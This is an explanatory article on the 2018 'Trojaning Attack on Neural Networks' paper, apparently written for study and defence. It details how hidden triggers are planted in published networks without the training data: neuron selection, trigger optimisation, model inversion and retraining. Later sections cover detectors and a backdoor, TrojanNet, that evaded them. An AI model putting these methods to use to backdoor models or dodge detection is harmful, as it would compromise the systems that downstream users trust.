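# "Trojaning Attack on Neural Networks" (2018): hidden triggers planted without the training data

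## How the attack works

A backdoor in a neural network is a hidden behaviour that appears only when an input contains a particular pattern, called the trigger. The network responds normally to other inputs, so its owner has little reason to suspect anything. *Trojaning Attack on Neural Networks* (Liu, Ma and colleagues, Network and Distributed System Security Symposium, February 2018) showed that an attacker can plant a backdoor in a network that somebody else trained and published, without access to the training data. The paper calls this trojaning. Liu's dissertation, *Trojan Attacks and Defenses on Deep Neural Networks*, uses "trojan" and "backdoor" for the same attack.

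The paper opens with a hypothetical case. A company publishes a network that steers a self-driving vehicle. An attacker downloads it, alters it so that the vehicle makes a U-turn whenever a special sign stands by the road, and republishes it. Tests on roads without the sign find nothing wrong. Inspecting the file does not help much either, because a network is a very large collection of numbers that an analyst cannot interpret as readily as a program's code, and the two versions differ only in some of those numbers.

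The paper's main example is VGG-Face, a public 38-layer face-recognition network that matches a photograph to one of the people in its training set. After the attack, the network still recognises the actors A.J. Buckley and Abigail Breslin. But if someone adds a small semi-transparent stamp to a photograph of Breslin, or of Jennifer Lopez, who was not in the training set, the network identifies the person as Buckley with high confidence.

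### The parts of a network that matter here

A classification network turns an input, such as the pixels of a photograph, into a label, such as a name. It does this in layers. Each layer consists of neurons, and a neuron is just a number that the network computes afresh for every input: it multiplies the values in the preceding layer by fixed numbers called weights, adds up the results and passes the sum through a simple function. Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg (2017), in *BadNets*, write this as

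aᵢ = φ(wᵢaᵢ₋₁ + bᵢ)

where aᵢ holds the values of the neurons in layer i, wᵢ the weights leading into that layer, bᵢ some added constants and φ the simple function. The last layer has one neuron for each label. The network converts their values into probabilities, and the label with the highest probability is its answer.

Training sets a network's weights by lowering a loss, which the trainer defines to measure how far the network's outputs are from the right answers on a set of labelled examples. The usual method, gradient descent, repeatedly calculates how a small change in each weight would affect the loss, then moves every weight a little in the direction that reduces it. Retraining is the same process, but it starts from weights that already work.

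Gradient descent can change a network's input instead of its weights. With the weights fixed, it adjusts the input's pixels until a chosen neuron reaches a desired value. Working backwards from a desired output or internal value to an input that produces it is called model inversion. The 2018 attack runs gradient descent on an input twice before changing any weights, first to make a trigger and then to make training examples.

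### What the attacker has and lacks

Liu and colleagues assume that the attacker has full access to the network's structure and weights, but took no part in the original training and has no access to the training or test data. These assumptions about what the attacker can do are called the threat model. They match what publishers usually do, since many release a trained network but keep the data back for privacy or copyright reasons. The attacker may then retrain the network on examples they have made themselves. The retrained network must classify ordinary inputs about as well as before (its clean accuracy) and assign inputs that carry the trigger to the target label, which is the answer the attacker chose (its attack success rate).

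The attacker in *BadNets*, which appeared in August 2017, is the one who trains the network, and so acts at an earlier stage. Gu and colleagues, at New York University, considered a user who either hands training to an outside firm or downloads a pre-trained network to adapt. The attacker may add examples to the training data, change the training settings or even write the weights by hand, but must keep the architecture the user expects and reach the accuracy the user demands on a private set of clean examples. The researchers poisoned the training set by copying some of the images, adding the trigger to the copies, giving the copies a false label and training on the mixture. With handwritten digits the attack worked even when the backdoored images made up only 10% of the training set. With American traffic signs the trigger was a sticker about the size of a Post-it note, and the network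 classified more than 90% of the stop signs that carried it as speed-limit signs.

A trojaned model from the 2018 attack and a BadNet can thus behave in the same way, but their attackers need different things. Poisoning requires training images to put the trigger on. Liu and colleagues' attacker arrives after training has ended and has to make substitutes for those images. This happens somewhere along what Gu and colleagues called the model supply chain (the route by which users find, download and retrain other people's models). The contrast between the two attacks is now standard. *Everyone's a little bit racist* (2026), a paper on a newer kind of backdoor, cites BadNets as the typical case of poisoning data and the 2018 attack as the typical case of manipulating weights directly. That division is a little too simple, because the 2018 attack also changes the weights by training on doctored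 examples, although its examples are synthetic.

Adversarial examples are inputs with small, often imperceptible changes that cause an honestly trained network to give a wrong answer. Gu and colleagues describe them as "bugs in non-malicious models". The attacker alters only the input, whereas a backdoor compromises the network itself, as Gu, Liu and colleagues note in the journal version of their paper. Researchers had also found universal perturbations, single patterns that cause errors on many different images, as *BadNets* had already noted. This weakens Liu, Ma and colleagues' further claim that their trigger differs by working on any input, while earlier attackers had to craft a separate perturbation for each one. The trojaning attacker does, however, rewrite the network to respond to the pattern and choose what the response will be.

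Earlier papers had also used the word trojan. Geigel (2013) trained a network on a compromised dataset, with modified code, so that its weights held a malicious payload alongside the data for its proper task. A specific input made the system interpret the hidden data as that payload. *Neural Trojans* (2017), by Liu, Xie and Srivastava of the University of Maryland (a different Liu), examined a vendor who trains a network with a hidden function and sells it. In its example, an access-control system admits a spy because the vendor trained it to treat the spy's face as an authorised person's. Both attacks need control of the training, a requirement the 2018 attack removes.

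### Making the trigger

The attacker begins with a mask, M, a grid the same size as the input, with a 1 wherever a pixel may change and a 0 everywhere else. The 1s can form any shape, such as a square or a ring, and in the paper's running example they form the outline of the Apple logo. The mask sets the position and size of the trigger, but the trigger's colours are chosen later.

Next the attacker picks a neuron in one of the inner layers to serve as the link between the trigger and the target label. Not every neuron will do. Liu and colleagues found that some hardly move however long one adjusts the pixels, and that these have weak connections to the neighbouring layers. They therefore choose the neuron t with the largest value of

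Σⱼ |W(j,t)|

where W(j,t) is the weight from neuron j in the preceding layer to neuron t. The absolute values are there because a strongly negative weight is as useful a lever as a positive one: to raise t, lower j. A neuron with incoming weights of 2, −3 and 1 would score 6, and one with weights of 0.5, 0.5 and −0.2 would score 1.2.

The formula for selecting a neuron measures how strongly it connects to the preceding layer as a whole. The paper describes the selected neuron as strongly connected to the trigger region, but the formula does not include the mask. In the paper's examples, the face network yields the same neuron, number 81, under three different masks. The finished triggers still strongly activated neuron 81, with values of 107.07, 94.89 and 128.77.

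Now the search can start. The pixels under the mask take random values and all the others are zero. With f(x) for the value of the chosen neuron on input x, and v for a high target value, the cost is

C(x) = (v − f(x))²

and if the attacker has picked several neurons, their squared gaps add up. Each round changes the input by

x ← x − r · (M ∘ ∂C/∂x)

Here ∂C/∂x measures how the cost changes with each pixel, r is the step size, and ∘ is entry-by-entry multiplication. Multiplying by M removes every change outside the mask. The search stops when the cost falls below a threshold or the search reaches the maximum number of rounds. The pattern inside the mask at that point is the trigger.

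In the paper's illustration, the neuron has a value of 0.1 when the input is the plain logo. The attacker sets a target of 100, and after the last round the value is 10. The squared gap between the value and the target, which the procedure tries to minimize, has fallen only from about 9,980 (99.9²) to 8,100 (90²). But the value has grown a hundredfold, which the authors call large enough for their purpose. The target serves only to push the value up, so the neuron does not have to reach it.

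Searching for a trigger changes no weights, so it cannot by itself reduce the influence of pixels outside the mask on the neuron, although "Trojaning Attack on Neural Networks" suggests that confining the search to the mask does this. When someone later puts the trigger on a real photograph, the rest of the face affects the neuron exactly as it did before. The attacker therefore needs a trigger whose effect on the neuron is large enough to dominate the effect of the rest of the face.

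### Replacing the training data

If an attacker retrained the network only on triggered images, all with the target label, the network would soon give that label to nearly everything. The retraining set must also contain examples of every other label, which would normally come from the training data. Without that data, Liu and colleagues generate the examples by inverting the network, one label at a time.

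For the face network they begin with an average of many faces from an unrelated public dataset. Take a person B from the original training set. In the illustration the network gives the average face a confidence of only 0.1 for B. Gradient descent then adjusts the pixels, all of them this time, to reduce

(1 − p(x))²

where p(x) is the network's confidence that the input x shows B. The cost starts at 0.9² = 0.81 and approaches zero as the confidence approaches 1. The attacker repeats this for every label, of which the face network has 2,622 according to the slides from Liu and colleagues' talk. It is by far the slowest part of the attack on that network.

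The finished image seldom looks like B. For retraining, a likeness is unnecessary, as long as the image leads the network to a confident answer of B, and the authors report that networks retrained on inverted images reach an accuracy comparable to that of networks retrained on the original ones. Inverted images do have a defect, however. They are full of abrupt jumps between neighbouring pixels, which a retrained network may adopt as features in their own right. After each step, therefore, a smoothing routine replaces the current image x with a nearby image y, the one that minimises

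E(x,y) + λV(y)

The first term measures how far the smoothed image has moved from the one before smoothing:

E(x,y) = ½ Σₙ (xₙ − yₙ)²

The sum runs over all pixels n. The second term measures how rough the smoothed image is, by comparing each pixel, in row i and column j, with the next one along in each direction:

V(y) = Σᵢ,ⱼ √[(yᵢ₊₁,ⱼ − yᵢ,ⱼ)² + (yᵢ,ⱼ₊₁ − yᵢ,ⱼ)²]

The paper describes this method as minimising the "total variance", though V is usually called total variation. The number λ sets the weight of V relative to the other term. At zero the image doesn't change, and at very high values it fades to a uniform grey or colour.

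To see why this removes specks, suppose one pixel stands 0.4 above an otherwise flat patch. It adds about 1.37 to V, because there is a jump on every side. Flattening it would add only ½ × 0.4² = 0.08 to E, so doing so lowers the total for any λ above about 0.06. Erasing a broad change of shade across a cheek would add much more to E, because many pixels would have to change, so the shading tends to survive.

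### Retraining, with the paper's numbers

Each inverted image gives two training examples. One is the plain image with its own label, B. The other is the same image with the trigger added and the target label, A. With one image per label, the face network would have 2,622 such pairs. The attacker retrains only the layers after the chosen neuron on these pairs, starting from the original weights.

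According to the slides, the attacker leaves the earlier layers unchanged for speed. It also follows from the design that freezing these layers preserves the trigger's effect on the neuron. The attacker computed the trigger's colours using the layers as they were, so changing them could weaken that effect. Because the trigger already activates the neuron, retraining only has to connect the neuron to the label.

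The paper's illustration simplifies the second path, from the chosen neuron to the target label A, to a single link. Retraining raises the link's weight from 0.5 to 1. The neuron's contribution to the score for A is its value multiplied by this weight.

| Input | Neuron's value | Contribution before retraining (weight 0.5) | Contribution after retraining (weight 1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 0.1 | 0.05 | 0.1 |
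| With trigger | 10 | 5 | 10 |

On a clean input, the new weight raises the contribution from 0.05 to 0.1, which is hardly noticeable. With the trigger, the contribution reaches 10, or 200 times the original 0.05. The trigger, which is generated before retraining, accounts for a factor of 100, and the new weight accounts for a factor of 2.

This also explains why the attacker generates a trigger instead of using an arbitrary logo, which the authors tried with poor results. They argue that an arbitrary logo has a small and fairly even effect on most neurons. Suppose it raised the chosen neuron only from 0.1 to 0.2. The link would then need a weight of 50 to contribute 10 to the score for A, and at that weight a clean input would contribute 5, so the network would start to identify other people as A even without the trigger.

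A milder form of the same problem exists even with a good trigger. Doubling the weight has added 0.05 to A's score on every clean input, which may change the answer for a face that the network could already barely tell from A's. Other weights have to fall to compensate, especially those on the remaining links into A. If a second neuron that feeds A has a value of 1 on a typical face, cutting its weight by 0.05 returns A's clean score to where it was. When the trigger is present, the same cut takes only 0.05 away from a contribution of 10, so it barely weakens the backdoor.

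Retraining makes these weight cuts automatically. Each training pair includes an image without the trigger, and the network is penalised when its output for such an image of B shifts towards A. The untriggered image of A limits the cuts, because the network would stop recognising the real A if the weights fell too far. Experiments are needed to test how well this balance holds on real photographs, which the retraining never uses.

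### What "data-free" means

The attack is data-free only in that it uses none of the original training data. For the face network, the search for artificial examples starts from an average of public face photographs, because a face-like image needs less change than random pixels do. The algorithm also accepts a random start. *Dataset Security for Machine Learning* (2020), a survey, describes the artificial examples as generated "from the model alone", which is accurate for a random start but slightly too strong for the face network.

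Liu, Ma and colleagues (2017) wrote in the abstract of an earlier version, a Purdue technical report, that they retrain the model "with external datasets", although the body of the report already describes the inversion procedure. In the 2018 abstract, they refer instead to reverse-engineered training data.

In *A Practical Trigger-Free Backdoor Attack on Neural Networks*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2024) describe a "data-free" attack that needs no access to any training data. They preserve the network's normal behaviour through distillation, which trains one network to reproduce the outputs of another. The 2018 attack requires model inversion, but their paper presents it only as a possible enhancement.

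The weaker sense is enough for the scenario of the downloaded and republished network, because anyone can collect public photographs of faces. Without the original data, however, the attacker cannot directly measure how much clean accuracy the altered network has lost on that data. Liu and colleagues had the original data for their experiments, and they state that they used it only to check whether the trojaned models still performed their original task.

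## What the authors' own experiments showed

Liu and colleagues tried the attack on five networks that others had built and published. Besides VGG-Face, they chose one that recognises spoken numbers, one that guesses a person's age range from a photograph, one that judges whether a sentence is positive or negative, and one that steers a car in a driving simulator. They tested all but the driving network on two sets of inputs. The "original" data came with the network, while the "external" data were similar inputs from elsewhere, such as photographs of people VGG-Face had not learned to recognise. They measured clean accuracy on the original data, then added the trigger to (or "stamped") both sets and measured the attack success rate.

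| Network | Neurons | Trigger | Clean accuracy before and after | Success on stamped original data | Success on stamped external data |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Faces | 15,241,852 | Stamp on 7% of the image | 78.0%, 75.4% | 95.5% | 100% |
| Speech | 4,995,700 | Noise over 10% of the recording | 99%, 96% | 100% | 100% |
| Age | 1,002,347 | Stamp on 7% of the image | 55.8%, 55.6% | 100% | 100% |
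| Sentence attitude | 19,502 | 5 words out of 64 | 79.0%, 75.5% | 90.8% | 88.6% |
| Simulated driving | 67,297 | Roadside billboard | Error 0.018, 0.018 | Error 0.393 | No test |

Each "before" accuracy is the reported accuracy plus the reported drop. The paper describes its accuracy column as the original network's, but the detailed face results list the same 75.4% for a trojaned network, so the column must show accuracy after the attack.

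The paper's introduction gives an average loss of 2.35%, which covers the first four networks. *TamperNN* (2019), a paper on detecting altered networks, mistakenly gives that figure for the face network alone. That network, VGG-Face, lost 2.6 points in the main result and 6.4 points with a square trigger.

The steering network outputs a wheel position between −1 and 1 rather than a label, so the authors measured its error as the squared distance from the correct position. They retrained it to turn slightly right when a certain billboard appeared. Its error stayed at 0.018 on the normal road but rose to 0.393 with the billboard in view, and the simulated car eventually left the track.

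Two of the other results look weaker on closer inspection. The age network sorts people into eight age ranges, and its accuracy on exact answers barely changed. But in their 2017 technical report, Liu and colleagues give a more lenient score, common for this task, which also accepts answers one range away from the correct one. That score fell by 8.5 points, to 80.6%, so the share of photographs that the network misjudged by two or more ranges nearly doubled, from about 11% to 19%. Someone checking only exact answers would miss this increase.

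The sentence network has only two labels, and the target was "positive". A clean network would label about half of a balanced set of sentences positive without any trigger, so only a success rate well above 50% is strong evidence that the trigger works. According to the technical report, a single trigger word ("affirming") reached 75.3% on the original data and 64.0% on external sentences. Three words did little better, and the rates approached 90% only with five. The authors say they picked neutral words, which is hard to accept for "affirming", or for "ruthless" in the five-word trigger.

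The tables use the term test accuracy, but a footnote in the paper describes the "original" data as the training data. The clean accuracies therefore measure how much the network retained of what it had already learned, not how well it handles new photographs of the same people. For faces, the set contained just one image per person, according to *ConFoc* (Villarreal-Vasquez and Bhargava, 2020), a Purdue paper on a method for repairing trojaned models.

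Villarreal-Vasquez and Bhargava also retested two face models that the authors had released, using 20 photographs each of 40 people. The models assigned stamped photographs to the target label 99.73% of the time with a square trigger and 81.18% with a watermark, compared with 86.8% and 59.1% in the 2018 paper. They chose these people because the models rarely misclassified them, so the clean accuracies, both above 90%, are little evidence of the full network's accuracy.

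For *DeepiSign-G* (2024), Abuadbba, Rhodes and colleagues at Data61, an Australian research organisation, retrained VGG-Face with the square trigger and replacement images that Liu and colleagues had published. Accuracy on clean images fell from 77.84% to 76.47%, and the attack succeeded on 79.80% of images stamped with the trigger. The attack therefore works when other researchers run it, though the rates vary by several points between tests.

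### Testing the design choices

Liu and colleagues first tested whether it matters which neuron the attack targets. In the face network, they compared neuron 81, which their formula selects, with a neuron picked at random. The search for a trigger raised neuron 81's activation from 0 to 107.06 but left the random neuron's at 0. After retraining, the attack through neuron 81 succeeded on 91.6% of faces from the original dataset stamped with the trigger, against 47.4% for the random neuron. The paper elsewhere gives 86.8% for what appears to be the same neuron 81 model, but the advantage is large either way. Accuracy on clean images was also higher with neuron 81, at 71.7% against 57.3%. However, the comparison used only one random neuron, and on stamped faces from outside the dataset that neuron did almost as well (99.7% against 100%). Retraining can evidently teach a network to react to a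 trigger that doesn't activate the chosen neuron, though with a greater loss of clean accuracy.

The second comparison was between a trigger designed to activate an inner neuron and one designed to raise the target label's output directly. The inner-neuron attack succeeded on 100% of both original and external faces stamped with the trigger, while the output-neuron attack succeeded on 18.7% of the original faces and 39.7% of the external ones. The attacker retrains only the layers after the chosen neuron, so choosing the output leaves nothing to retrain. The comparison therefore mainly shows how much retraining adds to what a trigger can do to an unmodified network. Clean accuracy was 78.0% in both cases, the same as before the attack.

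The authors had tried three other designs before settling on this one:

- **Incremental learning.** This technique adds a skill to a network through small weight changes, without the old training data. They trained VGG-Face on stamped photographs from Labeled Faces in the Wild, a public collection. The result reached 99% on those photographs but only 36% on stamped original faces, and clean accuracy fell by 4.5 points.
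- **Extrapolating the weights.** Here they assumed access to part of the training data. They trained networks on larger and larger portions of it, with and without the trigger, and tried to predict the weights that the full dataset would produce. The most balanced version had 64% clean accuracy and 68% success. A linear version managed 39% and 80%, which the paper's text gives the wrong way round.
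- **Starting from a given logo.** They looked for neurons that responded to an arbitrary logo and strengthened the links from those neurons to the labels. Clean accuracy was 65% and success 64%.

Smoothing the replacement images made a smaller difference. It raised clean accuracy from 69.7% to 71.4%, a gain of 1.7 points (given as 2.7 in the paper's text), and hardly changed the success rate.

The attack worked best when it used neurons in the middle layers. A neuron near the input sees only a small part of the image, so most of the trigger cannot affect it, while a neuron near the output leaves few layers to retrain. Using all the neurons in the layer instead of one cut success on stamped original faces from 86.8% to 53.4%, because the attacker then has to include neurons that barely respond. In the smaller speech network, success was 100% in both cases.

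The trigger's appearance mattered a lot. In the face network results, "known faces" are people in the original data and "strangers" are people in the external data.

| Trigger | Clean accuracy | Success on known faces | Success on strangers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4% of the image | 55.2% | 71.5% | 100% |
| 7% of the image | 72.0% | 98.8% | 100% |
| 10% of the image | 78.0% | 100% | 100% |
| Square | 71.7% | 86.8% | 100% |
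| Apple logo | 75.4% | 95.5% | 100% |
| Watermark | 74.8% | 59.1% | 100% |
| 0% transparent | 72.0% | 98.8% | 100% |
| 30% transparent | 71.7% | 86.8% | 100% |
| 50% transparent | 72.0% | 59.2% | 98.7% |
| 70% transparent | 71.8% | 36.2% | 91.0% |

The size of the stamp affects both of the attacker's goals. A larger stamp makes it easier for the network to distinguish stamped images from plain ones, so retraining has less effect on its results for plain images. When the stamp covered 10% of the image, the attack did not reduce clean accuracy, but a person would easily notice the stamp. When it covered 4%, clean accuracy fell by 22.8 points. Making the stamp more transparent mostly weakens the trigger and has little effect on clean accuracy.

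The watermark did badly because of pooling, a step in which the network keeps only the largest value in each small region. A watermark's effects are spread thinly over the whole picture, rather than concentrated like those of a compact stamp, so they seldom produce the largest value in any one region.

### Why known faces were harder to override

In every row of the table, strangers were at least as easy to misidentify as people the network already knew, and the gap was wide when the triggers were faint. Incremental learning showed the same pattern, with 99% success on strangers and 36% on known faces.

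The likely reason is that the trigger's label competes with the label the network would otherwise choose. VGG-Face matches every photograph to someone in its training set, so it labels a stranger arbitrarily and with low confidence. In the paper's demonstration, the original network's top guess had a confidence of 0.33 for Jennifer Lopez and 0.05 for the director Ridley Scott, compared with 0.99 for Abigail Breslin, who was in the training set. A stamp on Lopez's photograph only has to outweigh a weak guess, while one on Breslin's has to outweigh a strong and correct answer with most of her face still visible. Liu and colleagues explain the failure of incremental learning in much the same way, saying that the network's original values outweigh the small changes.

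The relevant figure depends on the attacker's purpose. An intruder who is new to a face-recognition lock counts as a stranger, so the rates in the last column apply. An employee who wants to pass for a colleague is a known face, so a faint or spread-out trigger would often fail.

### After the user adapts the network

People often download a network and retrain its last layers for a new task, which is called transfer learning. Liu and colleagues tested whether a backdoor survives this by retraining only the last two layers of the age network to recognise gender. The second of these layers only turns scores into probabilities.

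After very light retraining for a new two-way classification task, the network that began with a backdoor scored 76.2% on ordinary photographs, close to the 76.7% of one that began clean. On photographs stamped with the trigger, it scored 56.0%, against 74.8% for the clean one. The attacker could not choose the answer because the new task didn't include the old target label, an age range, but the trigger still disturbed the inner layers enough to bring the network's accuracy close to chance. This was a single test, and it doesn't show what would happen if the user retrained more of the network.

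Cleaning the inputs did not reliably stop the attack. Reducing the number of colours raised its success rate. On a network the authors had retrained to withstand blurring, the attack still succeeded on 52.1% of known faces and 98% of strangers' faces under the heaviest blurring.

### What the experiments leave open

According to the abstract, trojaned models can even be more accurate than the originals on public data. The authors got this result by including the test data in the retraining set. Clean accuracy then rose by 1.6 points for faces, 7.9 for age and 0.3 for sentences. It did not change for speech, although the authors write that all four models improved. Two general image classifiers, VGG16 and GoogLeNet, gained 2.7 and 0.3 points when the authors retrained and tested them on the same public image collection.

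Liu and colleagues acknowledge that such models are overfitted, meaning that they do better on those particular examples but not necessarily on new ones. They argue that a user who checks only the familiar benchmark might prefer the trojaned version. That is plausible, but for the first four networks this variant uses data that the basic attack does without. It also weakened the backdoor, which succeeded on 67.2% of stamped original faces, compared with 95.5% in the main result.

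The timings are inconsistent too. According to the text, the attack can trojan a very complex model "within a single day". For the face network, finding the trigger took 12.7 minutes and retraining took 218, but generating the replacement images took 5,000 minutes, or about three and a half days. In their talk slides, Liu and colleagues say "several days" and note that the laptop had no graphics processor, the kind of chip normally used for this work. The other four networks took from under two hours to about seven hours each. Even the slowest case took less time than the weeks or months that the paper gives for original training.

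For its main face result, the paper reports 95.5% success with a trigger that covers 7% of the image at 70% transparency, yet in a separate test a trigger with 70% transparency succeeded only 36.2% of the time. The label on the main result probably means 70% opacity, or 30% transparency, which would make the trigger much more visible than the label suggests. The tables support this inference. The comparison of shapes also lists 95.5% for the Apple logo, and the square in that comparison has the same clean accuracy and success rates as the trigger with 30% transparency.

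No experiment involved a real user. Liu and colleagues published trojaned face, speech, age and sentence models in their code repository, openly labelled and with their triggers, so that others could study them. But they declined, for security and ethical reasons, to upload trojaned versions of VGG16 and GoogLeNet to the site that hosted the originals. Their suggestion that users would be lured into downloading such models therefore remains a conjecture. They also did not test the attack in the physical world, since they added the stamps to image files digitally and the billboard stood in a simulator.

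### The defence the authors suggested

The paper ends by proposing one way to detect trojaned networks. Because a trojaned network is biased towards its target label, its wrong answers should include that label unusually often. Liu and colleagues counted the face network's wrong answers by label before and after the attack. The original network's errors were spread almost evenly over the labels, while the trojaned network's had a clear peak at the target. The researchers report similar patterns for the other trojaned models, but give no detection threshold or false-alarm rate.

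*Trojaning Attack on Neural Networks* also does not state whether the wrong answers came from photographs with the trigger, without it, or both. This affects how useful the check is. If it needs inputs with the trigger, a defender must already have the trigger, which the attacker is hiding. Jin et al. (2024), in *A Survey of Trojan Attacks and Defenses to Deep Neural Networks*, explain the check using such inputs.

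With plain photographs the check could still work in some cases. On a test set with one image for each of 2,622 people, the original face network would make about 577 errors and the trojaned one about 645. If those 645 errors were spread evenly, there would be less than one for every four labels, so even a dozen on a single label would look suspicious. But the 10% trigger caused no loss of clean accuracy, so there may be few if any extra errors to find. With only two labels, as in the sentence network, an untrojaned model may also favour one of them.

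Either way, to identify wrong answers, the defender needs inputs whose correct answers are known, and enough of them to cover many labels. For VGG-Face, that means identified photographs of hundreds or thousands of the people it was trained to recognize. A user who downloads only the network would have to collect them.

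## What later tests of detection found

The 2018 paper proposed detecting trojans by counting a model's wrong answers by label, but this check proved unreliable. In *Neural Cleanse* (2019), Wang, Yao and colleagues found that it consistently failed on a trojaned traffic-sign classifier. More successful detectors rely on inversion, which is also central to the attack. A defender can work backwards from a label to find a hidden trigger, much as the attacker works backwards from a neuron to create one.

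Since the 2018 paper, other researchers have used the trojaned models its authors released, or re-created the attack, to test new detectors and new backdoors, usually alongside BadNets. *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence* (Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues, 2026), the final report of TrojAI, lists the paper among four foundational works on backdoors. TrojAI is a backdoor-detection programme that IARPA, the research agency of the US intelligence services, began in 2020.

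### Searching for a suspiciously small trigger

It takes a large change to the pixels to make an ordinary network assign photographs of many different people to a single label, but a backdoor lets a small patch do it. The 2018 experiments are consistent with this, since a trigger aimed directly at the target label usually failed when the face network's weights were unaltered.

Neural Cleanse looks for such shortcuts. The defender needs the network and some correctly labelled inputs, but no example of the trigger. For each label t, the search adds a pattern Δ to every clean image x through a mask m:

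x′ = (1 − m) ∘ x + m ∘ Δ

The mask holds a number between 0 and 1 for each pixel, where 0 keeps the original pixel and 1 replaces it. Gradient descent adjusts the mask and the pattern together to minimise

ℓ(t, f(x′)) + λ|m|

over the clean images. Here f(x′) is the network's output, ℓ measures how far that output is from label t, and |m| is the sum of the mask's values, or roughly the number of pixels replaced. The number λ sets how strongly the search favours small patterns, and the program keeps adjusting it so that the pattern still sends more than 99% of the images to t.

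Repeating the search for every label gives one pattern size per label. The defender finds the median size, then the distance of each size from it, and then the median of those distances, called the MAD. Each label's anomaly index is

|size − median| / (1.4826 × MAD)

where the constant puts the result on the scale of standard deviations if the sizes follow a normal distribution. The defender flags any label whose pattern is smaller than the median and whose index is above 2. Suppose seven labels have sizes of 20, 90, 95, 100, 105, 110 and 115. The median is 100 and the MAD is 10, so the first label has an index of 80/14.826, or about 5.4.

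Wang and colleagues tried this on four BadNets models and two of the Purdue face models, one with a square trigger and one with a watermark. All six had an index above 3, while their clean counterparts stayed below 2. The search flagged the attacker's label in both face models, but in the one with the square trigger it also flagged a label the attacker had not targeted. Fully searching all 2,622 labels could have taken up to 17 days, so the researchers ran a brief search for every label and completed it only for the most suspicious ones and a random sample of the rest.

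| Result on the Purdue face models | Square | Watermark |
|---|---|---|
| Size of the real trigger | 3,481 | 3,598 |
| Size of the recovered trigger | 311 | 574 |
| Attack success before repair | 99.9% | 97.6% |
| Attack success after retraining with the recovered trigger | 3.7% | 0% |
| Attack success after retraining on clean images only | 10.9% | 0% |
| Clean accuracy before repair | 70.8% | 71.4% |
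| Clean accuracy after retraining with the recovered trigger | 79.2% | 78.8% |

The recovered triggers worked, but they differed from the real ones. In the BadNets models they appeared in the right place with roughly the right shape. In the two face models they appeared elsewhere in the image and were about 11 and 6 times smaller than the originals (the paper's text gives at least ten times for both). Wang and colleagues attribute this to the way the attack ties the target label to particular neurons, which a range of patterns can activate. The search finds the smallest of these patterns, so a defense that looked for the recovered trigger would miss the attacker's.

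This mismatch also hampered the first attempt to remove the trojan. The researchers used the recovered trigger to find the neurons that responded to it and switched off 30% of the neurons in the second-to-last layer of the square model. The recovered trigger then worked only 10.1% of the time, but the real one still worked 87.3% of the time.

Retraining worked much better. The researchers took a tenth of the original training data, stamped the recovered trigger on a fifth of those images, kept the correct labels and trained for a single pass. Even retraining on clean images alone removed most of the backdoor from the face models, whereas the BadNets backdoors still succeeded more than 93% of the time. The 2018 attack retunes a few neurons very heavily, which apparently makes it easier to undo. However, a tenth of VGG-Face's training data is about 260,000 labelled photographs, and the attack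 assumes that publishers keep such data private.

### Stimulating one neuron at a time

Several of the 2018 authors later built a detector, described in *ABS* (Liu, Lee and colleagues, 2019). It starts with the kind of neuron inside the network that their attack exploits. ABS stands for artificial brain stimulation, by analogy with applying a current to part of a brain and observing the response.

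ABS runs the network on a clean image, then varies one neuron's value over a wide range while holding the other neurons in its layer at their normal values, and records the score of each label. A neuron that serves a backdoor should raise the same label sharply on every image. For each neuron and label, ABS therefore takes the smallest effect across all the images, then ranks neurons by the gap between the label they raise most and the runner-up. A neuron that represents an ordinary feature tends to raise several labels, or to work only on some images.

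For the ten highest-ranked neurons, ABS searches for a small input pattern that activates the neuron while disturbing its neighbours as little as possible. This is the attack's trigger search with extra conditions. ABS then stamps the pattern on clean images that the search did not use. If nearly all of them change to one label, the model probably contains a backdoor.

Liu and colleagues tested ABS on 177 trojaned and 144 clean models, using one clean image per label. On the two face models and the age model from the 2018 paper, the recovered triggers caused 100% of the test images to be classified as the target label. For the clean versions, the best patterns did this for 10% of images on the face models and 38% on the age model. Across the other models, the rate was usually above 90%, and the lowest was 77%, on a traffic-sign detector.

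Success on the three Purdue models is unsurprising because the researchers were looking for their own attack. ABS relies on the assumption that a single neuron can reveal the backdoor, and the 2018 attack normally works through a single neuron. The researchers also built three kinds of backdoor intended to act through many neurons. ABS still found them, but had to examine 40 candidates instead of ten.

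The ABS paper compares ABS with Neural Cleanse, but the percentages it reports for the two methods measure different things. On small photographs with triggers covering 6% of the image, Neural Cleanse detected 60% to 73% of the backdoors with the full training set and 7% to 27% with one image per label. The figures for ABS, 98% to 100%, are average success rates of recovered triggers, not shares of models detected. On VGG-Face, ABS took about five hours and Neural Cleanse had not finished after 96 hours, but Neural Cleanse was run without the shortcut that its own paper had used on the same network.

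In one experiment the researchers had no sample images, so they made some by inverting the network, as the 2018 attacker does. For 20 of 23 trojaned models, they still recovered a trigger that worked on at least 80% of images. They tried this on only one type of network and do not claim that it works in general.

### A backdoor that the detectors missed

Tang, Du and colleagues (2020), in *An Embarrassingly Simple Approach for Trojan Attack in Deep Neural Networks*, built a backdoor that leaves the original network's weights unchanged. The attacker attaches TrojanNet, a separate network of 32 neurons, to the main one. TrojanNet reads a four-by-four-pixel patch and can recognise 4,368 black-and-white patterns. It is trained to output zero on any other input, so that the main network determines the answer. When one of the patterns appears, TrojanNet overrides the main network.

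Tang and colleagues tested two detectors, Neural Cleanse and NeuronInspect, on a traffic-sign classifier. Both gave BadNets and the Purdue attack an anomaly index above 2, while TrojanNet scored about the same as a clean model. They had re-created the Purdue attack with real training images to save time, so their version differed from the data-free original. They did not test ABS.

The two attacks differ in whether the gradient can guide a search for the trigger. In the 2018 attack, retraining strengthens a link that carries weak signals as well as strong ones, so each small step towards the trigger raises the target label's score a little. With TrojanNet, the score barely changes until the pattern is almost complete, so the search has no direction to follow. Participants in TrojAI later developed GRASP, a method that makes ordinary backdoors behave similarly by reducing how quickly the output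 changes around the trigger. Reese and colleagues report that it defeats gradient-based inversion.

TrojanNet has an obvious weakness: it adds layers to the network, which a user would find by comparing the file with the published design. The 2018 attack changes only the values of existing weights. Tang and colleagues also describe a search aimed at individual neurons, which recovered the trigger's position in a preliminary trial.

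### Blind tests on hidden models

In all these studies the researchers chose both the detector and the models. TrojAI separated the two jobs. A test team led by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology trained clean and trojaned models and published some of them for practice. The competing teams submitted their detectors as sealed software, which the institute ran without a network connection on other, hidden models. The competitors included Purdue, and Xiangyu Zhang and Shiqing Ma, who co-wrote the 2018 paper, also co-wrote the final report.

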